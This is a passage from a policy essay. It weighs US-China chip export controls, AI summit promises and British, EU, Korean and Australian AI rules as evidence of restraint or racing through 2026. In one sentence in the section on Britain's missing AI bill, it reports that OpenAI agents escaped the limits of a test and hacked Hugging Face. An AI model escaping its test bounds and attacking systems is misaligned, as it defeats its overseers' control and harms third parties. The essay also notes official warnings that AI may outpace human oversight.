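When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It was thinking of customers in places such as the Gulf, not of reassuring Beijing. The same day, it warned companies worldwide that using AI chips from China's Huawei could break American law.

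The H20 decision in July 2025 was part of a trade bargain with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that the chips were included in the deal under which China would resume shipments of rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a reason that a government in a race might well give. The next month, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

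In Busan that October, Trump and Xi again agreed that each side would ease some controls. Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Beijing suspended its latest rare-earth rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* reports that in December Trump announced a deal with Xi to loosen the H200 restrictions, and that Nvidia's best chips remained banned. The US government's share of the revenue was 25% this time.

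BIS's January 2026 rule for the H200 protected American AI development. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and shipments to China could not exceed half of the same product's US sales. BIS would consider applications only for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score 36,000 or more, do not.

There is some evidence that controls have been delayed as well as dropped. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the administration had frozen new export controls on China to protect trade talks. A wish for better relations therefore probably holds controls back at times, but here those relations concerned tariffs, soybeans and magnets.

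Summit endorsements predicted export controls even less well, though the sample is only two governments. The United States refused the Paris statement in February 2025, then spent most of a year loosening its chip controls. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and tightened its chip controls that November. China endorsed the Paris statement and added rare earths to its control list eight weeks later.

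### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

The talks between Washington and Beijing are a better test than the summits because each side was addressing the rival that its controls were meant to affect. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. They did not sign a joint document. The White House and the Chinese government published separate summaries of the meeting, which agree on the nuclear point, but neither mentions a way to check compliance.

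The agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was real and addressed a serious danger, but it is harder to say that it restrained anyone. The United States had already promised in a 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in decisions to use these weapons, and American officials had been urging China to say the same, so Washington gave up nothing it had planned. Beijing made a public statement that others can now quote back to it, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it had ever considered automating a launch.

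Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the United States issued its rules on memory and chipmaking equipment, and China responded the next day with its ban on three minerals. Neither government had promised anything about exports, so neither broke its word. But their agreement about nuclear weapons did not predict how they would act on chips. In May 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that little further cooperation on AI had followed.

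### Trump and Xi in Beijing and Washington

In Beijing in May 2026, the two governments gave similar accounts of what they had agreed but stressed different purposes. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that the two countries should work together on developing and governing the technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier spoken of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim suits competing governments because it restricts third parties.

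The last AI talks between Trump and Xi produced no signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive and a member of the American delegation, gave a slightly different impression when Bloomberg Television asked him about Nvidia's H200 chip. He said he had not raised it directly, but that Trump "had some conversations with the leaders". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that leaving chips to separate meetings might help the dialogue. He may be right, but a dialogue that leaves out chips cannot test whether either side would give up a control to secure cooperation.

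By then the main obstacle to H200 sales was in China. Stan reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. In July an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

Beijing was forgoing chips that would have helped its companies train better models, but its motive was more likely to protect the market for Chinese chips and reduce dependence on American suppliers than to show restraint. Huang thought so, and Bessent later said that orders were few because China was trying to "build out their own chip stack". A government can slow its companies now in order to compete harder later. Stan also reports that Beijing described a proposal from within the AI industry for a slowdown as fearmongering, which would be an odd response from a government that wanted to slow down.

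The Washington meeting on 24 September produced more stated commitments. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), reports "common understanding on many issues".

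An incident channel could be valuable. If an AI agent built by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would want to hear quickly that the break-in was not an attack. But the channel doesn't require either country to build less, test more or sell more chips.

More of the fact sheet dealt with trade, including better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and continued work on American complaints about rare-earth supplies. The two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), and left technology restrictions for the next round of talks.

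### A new rule on the day of the Shenzhen meeting

The United States tightened its controls just before the third meeting. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), confirms that the administration issued the rule as Trump set off for China.

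Earlier controls dealt with who received a chip. A Chinese company that could not import one could still rent computing time on the same chip in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
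- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS thinks chips in these countries are especially likely to be diverted.
- Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt from the data-centre requirement.

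BIS will consider data-centre applications case by case, so this part of the rule is not an outright ban. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which BIS says it never enforced, so the repeal removed little in practice. The new requirements restrict a source of computing power that Chinese companies were using. Reuters reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department put off writing a replacement for the diffusion rule.

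China objected before the leaders met. Guo accused Washington of abusing export controls, and Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes a Chinese official as saying that the rule "run[s] counter to the common understandings between the two countries".

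This was a small test of whether earlier statements constrain later policy. An official cited past understandings to oppose a new rule, as in rhetorical entrapment, but the United States went ahead two days later. The test was not a hard one for Washington, because the official did not point to any promise that the rule broke, and the published results of the September meeting contain no promise about chips. A quotable commitment to leave chip rules alone might have been more awkward to break.

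The governments' accounts of the meeting itself also differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither chips nor the agreement Bessent described to CNBC, which was about keeping humans involved in military decisions. On AI, it reports only that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments included it in their summaries.

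*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a threat to the détente. Bessent expressed no regret about the curbs. He said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, the proper restrictions would be in place, and American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

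The rule's date has several possible explanations. Reuters notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi, which suggests that the timing was a bargaining tactic. The Commerce Department was also under pressure at home. Journalists had reported that it ignored chip smuggling, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The department may not have chosen the date, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent, who announced the understanding on military AI, runs the Treasury, so it is harder to attribute the timing to one department not knowing what another was doing.

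Whatever the reason, the administration could easily have waited a week. It had left the issue alone for more than a year, and BIS had not agreed to anything that required a rule before the summit. The administration's decision not to wait is fairly good evidence that talks about AI safety were not holding back chip controls, but a single decision made under unusual domestic pressure is not conclusive.

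### Racing, security or time for safety?

People who agree on all these dates still disagree about what chip controls mean. The simplest view is that racing involves both advancing and slowing the rival, and that chip controls do the second. According to the November rule, its restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from certain countries to train advanced models on American chips. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad rule, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

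Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, link Biden's controls partly to a reported wish to beat China to AGI, a race they believe China had not entered. They also report that cooperation has suffered. American experts have argued that the controls made it harder to work with China on AI governance. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, and the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. If the controls drive away the people Washington would need to negotiate with, they make mutual restraint less likely, even when their purpose is defensive.

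American officials describe the controls as security policy. The November rule lists the dangers, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government can refuse to sell a rival the means of making weapons and still cooperate with it on accidents. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar argument in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They think Washington has an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents whether or not it trusts Beijing, and can do so without sharing its frontier models or slowing its own development.

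The security defence is weak because the rules restrict chips mainly by power, not by use. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile laboratory need the same chip to train a large model, and the licence requirement covers both. Officials reply, correctly, that they cannot know what a buyer will do with a chip after delivery. The exemption for shopping and social media systems suggests an attempt to spare harmless uses, but it also leaves the restrictions concentrated on the general-purpose models at the centre of the competition.

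Most officials who support the controls are probably motivated by both security and racing, but the two motives imply different policies when chips improve. A government that restricts a chip because of what it can do should keep restricting it after a better one appears, while a government that wants to stay ahead can release the older chip once its own companies have the newer one. The H200 decision looks more like an attempt to stay ahead, because the US government allowed sales of a chip more than three times as powerful as its own 2022 limit while withholding the generation above it. Money could also explain the decision, since the government was taking a quarter of the revenue.

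A third view is that controls give American companies more time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Suppose American companies are 8 months ahead of Chinese ones, and controls increase the lead to 14. The Americans could then spend 6 months on extra testing and still be 8 months ahead. Without the controls, the same testing would cut their lead to 2 months, and they might be too frightened to do it.

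This argument is stronger than it may sound to critics of racing, because fear of a close rival is one of the main reasons to neglect safety. But China may respond by building its own chip industry sooner, as it is trying to do, which would shorten the American lead. That lead is also shared by several American companies that compete with each other. If one of them stops for 6 months, it may stay ahead of China but fall behind another American company. Unless the companies coordinate or the government makes them all wait, none of them has much reason to use the extra time for safety.

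### Limits on a rival and limits on oneself

In that example, the restraint is the 6 months of testing. If the American companies release every model as soon as it is ready, the controls leave them 14 months ahead, and the most dangerous models arrive on the same date as they would have without the controls. Export controls therefore cannot count as restraint by the country that imposes them, whether they are American limits on China's computing power or Chinese limits on rare earths.

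Export controls cost the United States money, because Nvidia loses sales in China and the government loses tax revenue. Giving up revenue to slow a rival shows that the government cares about staying ahead, so as a costly signal it points towards racing. The controls may also speed up American development. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to a company in Beijing is available to one in California, and the conditions on H200 sales protected the supply for American buyers.

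A rule that showed restraint would limit the United States itself. The November rule instead requires a licence before a data centre in Malaysia can sell a large amount of computing power to a Chinese laboratory. A matching rule might require an American laboratory to show that a model is safe before using the same amount of computing power to train its successor. The two governments could also agree on a ceiling for both countries and allow inspectors to check it. Nothing published after Lima, Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen contains such a limit.

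## What became of the safety commitments

A government that wanted to limit its own side's AI could agree to tests, risk thresholds or inspections. Most summit wording is too vague to check, but the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each produced a few promises specific enough for outsiders to tell later whether they were kept. In New Delhi, governments mostly took note of voluntary initiatives and made few commitments of their own.

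| Promise | Made at | What happened | Would keeping it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on frontier AI | Bletchley | Interim report in May 2024; full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | No |
| State bodies to test models | Bletchley and Seoul | Institutes in the UK, the US, Japan, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere | Only if they can hold up a release |
| Independent testing before release | Bletchley | Often kept, but voluntary; Britain briefly lost access in September 2026 | A little |
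| A network linking the institutes | Seoul | Launched in November 2024 | No |
| Ministers' proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | No agreed proposals by the Paris summit | Yes, if enforced |
| Companies' safety frameworks, with thresholds | Seoul | Twelve of twenty companies had published one by spring 2025 | Yes, if followed |
| A UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Paris | The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 | No |

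### Reports, institutes and meetings

Governments have mostly kept their promises to study AI and to talk about it. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week after Bletchley, announced a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report became the International AI Safety Report. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) says that more than 100 experts have worked on it, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments. The promised follow-up summits also took place, though France held its summit three months late.

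Governments have also set up AI safety institutes. Britain launched the first at Bletchley, and it now has over a hundred technical staff. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed the international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Most institutes cost little compared with competing in AI. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, a small fraction of what South Korea wants to spend on processors in 2027 alone.

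Governments have been dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the institutes' international network dropped the word in December. But the British institute kept testing models for loss of control after its renaming, so the new names are weak evidence of what the institutes do.

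### Testing before release

The Bletchley promise closest to a limit was the agreement to test frontier models before and after release. Governments promised to develop testing "depending on their circumstances". Companies agreed to support independent tests of "the next iteration of their models", which, read literally, covers only one generation.

For a while, the arrangement gave Britain's institute more access than its wording required. Cavanaugh and Singer report that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in early 2026. In September, the company released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic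 declined to submit a second model later that month.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain regained access on 12 October, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

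This looks a little like a commitment that bound a later government. The United States was one of the ten countries behind the Bletchley text on testing. A later American government acted against its spirit, but gave way within weeks after an ally objected. However, Narayan credited close work with American officials and a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, not anything signed in 2023. He also warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not count on the outcome lasting.

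British law could not have helped him. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Companies don't have to give it access, tell it about incidents, or act on its findings when their own assessment differs.

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, since it has plenty of inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

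### The thresholds ministers planned

The Seoul ministers had hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit.

A usable threshold needs a capability, a test for it and a consequence. A government might decide that a model crosses the threshold if it lets people with ordinary laboratory training complete most steps towards making a dangerous virus. Testers would compare volunteers who had the model with volunteers who didn't. If the model made enough difference, its developer could not release it until safeguards brought that difference back down. Agreeing on how much difference is enough is the hard part, because any number implies that some level of risk is acceptable.

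The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024. Governments still came to the Paris summit without agreed proposals, and the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. Twenty-one months later, the Commons committee listed ten gaps in British policy on AI safety. The first was that Britain had still not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds, although it had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

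Ministers had promised only to aim for proposals, so it is hard to say that they broke their word. No government appears to have faced any consequences for missing the date. The pledge therefore looks so far like one that governments could make without having to act on it, even though it was more precise than almost anything else the summits produced.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out thresholds for intolerable risk and what the company would do as a model approached them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds. Nothing that governments signed at the four summits included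 a similar commitment to stop a project.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in spring 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before the Seoul summit, which probably helped spread the practice. Publishing a framework is the easy part, though, and independent trackers have judged their contents.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The scores are low partly because the standard was demanding for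 such new frameworks, as aviation has had a century to develop its own.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct, such as what testing a company reports and how it protects whistleblowers. Independent experts grade each company in six areas, using published evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies were in the D range. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so its choice of questions is not neutral. However, Stelling and colleagues also found large weaknesses using a different method.

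Governments did very little when companies fell short. By the Paris deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft safety framework, which it said would apply to future models. It finished the framework in August 2025, and no government penalised it for the delay. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalties.

The best example of critics using a summit promise against its maker concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Such criticism is how a promise is supposed to become a constraint, but here it came from individual legislators and was directed at a company, and the government took no part.

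### Britain's missing AI bill

If governments had meant the summit language to lead to binding rules, Britain should have been among the first to move towards them. It hosted the Bletchley summit, and the November 2023 ministerial statement said international agreements should be "underpinned by a robust domestic regulatory framework for AI".

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *IT Essentials*. Peter Kyle, the party's first technology secretary after the election, had said Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier companies release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. What followed was a long postponement:

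- July 2024: the new government dropped an AI bill from the King's Speech, its yearly list of planned laws, at the last minute and without giving a reason (GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*).
- Autumn 2024 to summer 2025: Computing reports that ministers planned a short bill making companies share frontier models with the institute, then delayed it twice.
- December 2025: Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill (CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2025)).
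- May 2026: the next King's Speech left it out too, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.
- September 2026: the government declined to back a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

By then the pressure to legislate had grown. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told another committee later that month that the government was keeping the full range of interventions "under consideration".

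He was blunter at a Labour conference event, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that the copyright claim overstated the law. Using unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from the copyright owners, which makes training expensive but doesn't forbid it. A shortage of electricity isn't restraint either, and ministers are trying to get more data centres built.

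Britain's three most recent prime ministers have described AI differently. Rishi Sunak spoke of shared risk at Bletchley and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Keir Starmer wanted to win a global race. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants to draw "a line in the sand". None has passed a law on frontier AI, so the change in language has not yet predicted a change in the rules.

The "yet" matters because on 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to a less visible bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed regulations and an industry consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those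 that refuse. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model.

Smith opposes the clause, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it and partly because it might make companies slower to offer Britain their models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. If she is right, the clause requires a larger sacrifice from Britain than any declaration the country has signed, which would make it a stronger sign of restraint. But the clause is about cyber security, and Burnham accepts that the bill doesn't cover all the problems AI raises.

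### Binding rules elsewhere

Australia kept its cheaper safety commitment and dropped the more expensive one. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing and human oversight. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing them. That December, the National AI Plan dropped them in favour of existing laws and confirmed A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute.

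The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 (August 2028 for AI inside products like medical devices). Negotiations on the final text were due to start on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026). The delay would help companies that build frontier models less than companies that use AI, so it is a retreat from regulation but not much of a concession to a frontier race.

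South Korea's parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. The obligation is binding, but the fine is too small to make any large company hold back a model.

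The US federal government, by contrast, dropped its reporting requirement. Two days before Bletchley, President Biden had ordered developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

In 2026, however, the Trump administration restricted a frontier model after its release. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* reports that a US export directive took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market within three days of its public release, at least for people who were not American citizens. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let American officials review models before release.

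The Fable directive is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a government in a race never limits its own companies. Because of it, an American company lost sales and its customers lost access to a product. But it was an export measure, and Anthropic was soon discussing how to supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, so the directive kept a powerful model in the United States more than it slowed anyone's development. It also proves that the federal government can act within days when it wants to, so a lack of power is an unlikely reason for the absence of a federal limit on training.

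### Can anyone trace a law to a summit?

None of these laws takes its authority from a summit declaration. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU legislators were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models before the Bletchley summit. South Korean legislators had also been debating AI bills for years. Hosting the summit may have sped them up, and the law gives a legal basis to the safety institute that Seoul had promised. That would be a summit promise becoming law, but the institute does not limit anyone.

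California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. According to the Act, major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. Most of them started after promising to do so in Seoul. If that promise made the practice normal, and the practice made the law easier to pass, then the voluntary promise helped create a legal obligation for the companies that made it.

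But the idea of a compulsory framework predates the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months earlier, a California senator introduced a stricter bill that required safety protocols from frontier developers. The governor vetoed it. The summit at most made the second attempt look less radical. The promises that became binding were also the companies' own. The federal government, which signed the Seoul declaration, has since tried to stop states from passing such laws.

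### Does talk of a race delay the rules?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, offers an explanation for why so many rules were postponed or abandoned. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Once governments believe this, every rule seems to help the rival, and international coordination is reduced to nonbinding declarations. Each country drops its safeguards because it expects the others to, and all of them end up less safe.

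Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
2. Regulation slows innovation a great deal. Abiri answers that clear rules often help companies, by reducing uncertainty about what they will be liable for.
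3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks it does the reverse, because the same models can help attackers break into computers or make biological weapons.

The first reply is weaker than it was in 2025. METR examined AI research at Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. If better models help a company build the next ones, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. A government that believes this has a better argument for racing than Abiri allows. It also has more reason to worry about control, because the people meant to check each model would have less time.

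The thesis fits some of what governments have done. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress in 2025 that without it the United States would lose to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban. But the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, even though senators could have used the same argument about China to keep it.

Other cases fit no better. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers and still passed a safety law. The EU talks of joining the race but has the strictest AI law of any large economy. China has required companies to register public chatbots with regulators since 2023, and its AI industry has still grown quickly. Australia wasn't in a frontier race but dropped its guardrails anyway, mainly because its economic advisers thought they would cost too much. Race talk is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a government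 to abandon a rule. It may still make abandoning one easier, and that seems most likely in the United States.

Britain's delays suggest that dependence on American models is another cause. A government that needs these models for its cyber defences has reason not to upset American companies or the White House, whether or not it thinks of AI as a race. British ministers saw how quickly they could lose test access when it was withdrawn in September.

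### The British statement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The transcript of the hearing is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

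In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham calls for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. AI should serve good purposes such as medicine and be kept from bad actors.

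Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact". The announcement doesn't mention a race, so it counts as cooperative language, not a disavowal. It is more precise than the Paris or New Delhi texts. But none of the guardrails limits how fast or how far anyone may develop AI, which is surprising because fear of self-improving AI prompted the announcement.

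The £500 million of new Budget funding mentioned in the announcement has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, as well as tests of frontier models. Burnham's office does not say how much will go to testing. A government in a race would also want better cyber defences, so the total is not clear evidence of restraint.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants an international agreement on common principles before a British law and has no timetable for a bill. The 2023 ministerial statement put domestic rules first, as support for international agreements. The new order is defensible because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law might only persuade them to release models elsewhere. But Britain has made its restraint depend on governments it cannot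 control, including an American one that rejects global regulation of AI. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain can drop the plan without breaking a promise.

Several dates will help to show whether the government means it.

| What the government has said | When | What would show it kept |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards | Before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026 | Standards that include a test a model could fail |
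| It will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No date | The power to inspect AI companies survives, and regulations follow |
| £500 million for testing, cyber defence and public services | Future budgets | A separate figure for model testing, and accounts showing the money spent |
| A Manchester Compact on AI safety | November 2027 | Agreed thresholds, outside inspection, and signatures from the United States and China |
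| National law only after common principles | No date | A bill that lets somebody delay or stop a release |

The publications and meetings are the easiest to deliver, and the record since Bletchley suggests that the government will deliver most of them, but that would be weak evidence of restraint. The last row is a better test. Burnham conceded that governments might need to put safeguards in place before the November 2027 summit, and a bill before then would be good evidence that he was not merely waiting for others.

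His ministers have so far asked developers for restraint but have not ordered it. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," Narayan told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No British law lets him enforce this, and the Commons committee lists the missing power to stop a release among the ten gaps it identified.

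### A delay that a company chose

On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had already delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

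Even if the delay has little effect, it involved a company doing less than it could have, which none of the four guardrails did. It isn't evidence of restraint by any government, because no official ordered it and Anthropic can end it at any time. A Conservative MP asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed Anthropic's pause, or proposals for American powers to halt AI development, with the United States. In its reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office mentioned regular contact, a recent G7 meeting and the four guardrails, but didn't say whether anyone had raised either subject.

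Anthropic says it wants governments to do more. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to MPs from the head of Anthropic's British office, cites Amodei's five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. That limit would go further than anything Burnham has proposed. A leading AI company has commercial reasons to welcome a rule that would stop rivals from catching up, but this rule would constrain Anthropic too, and more than a delay it can cancel.

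The same letter shows the limits of voluntary openness. Anthropic let METR see internal documents for a study of AI research at the company, but removed parts of the published report because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says in a reply also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) that the explanation reinforces concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December.

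His request is an early test of Burnham's third guardrail, independent checking. If Anthropic agrees, Parliament will see the evidence only because the company chose to show it. If Anthropic refuses, the committee can formally demand the document, but its powers are hard to enforce, particularly against a company based in San Francisco.

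## Experiments on promises and broken promises

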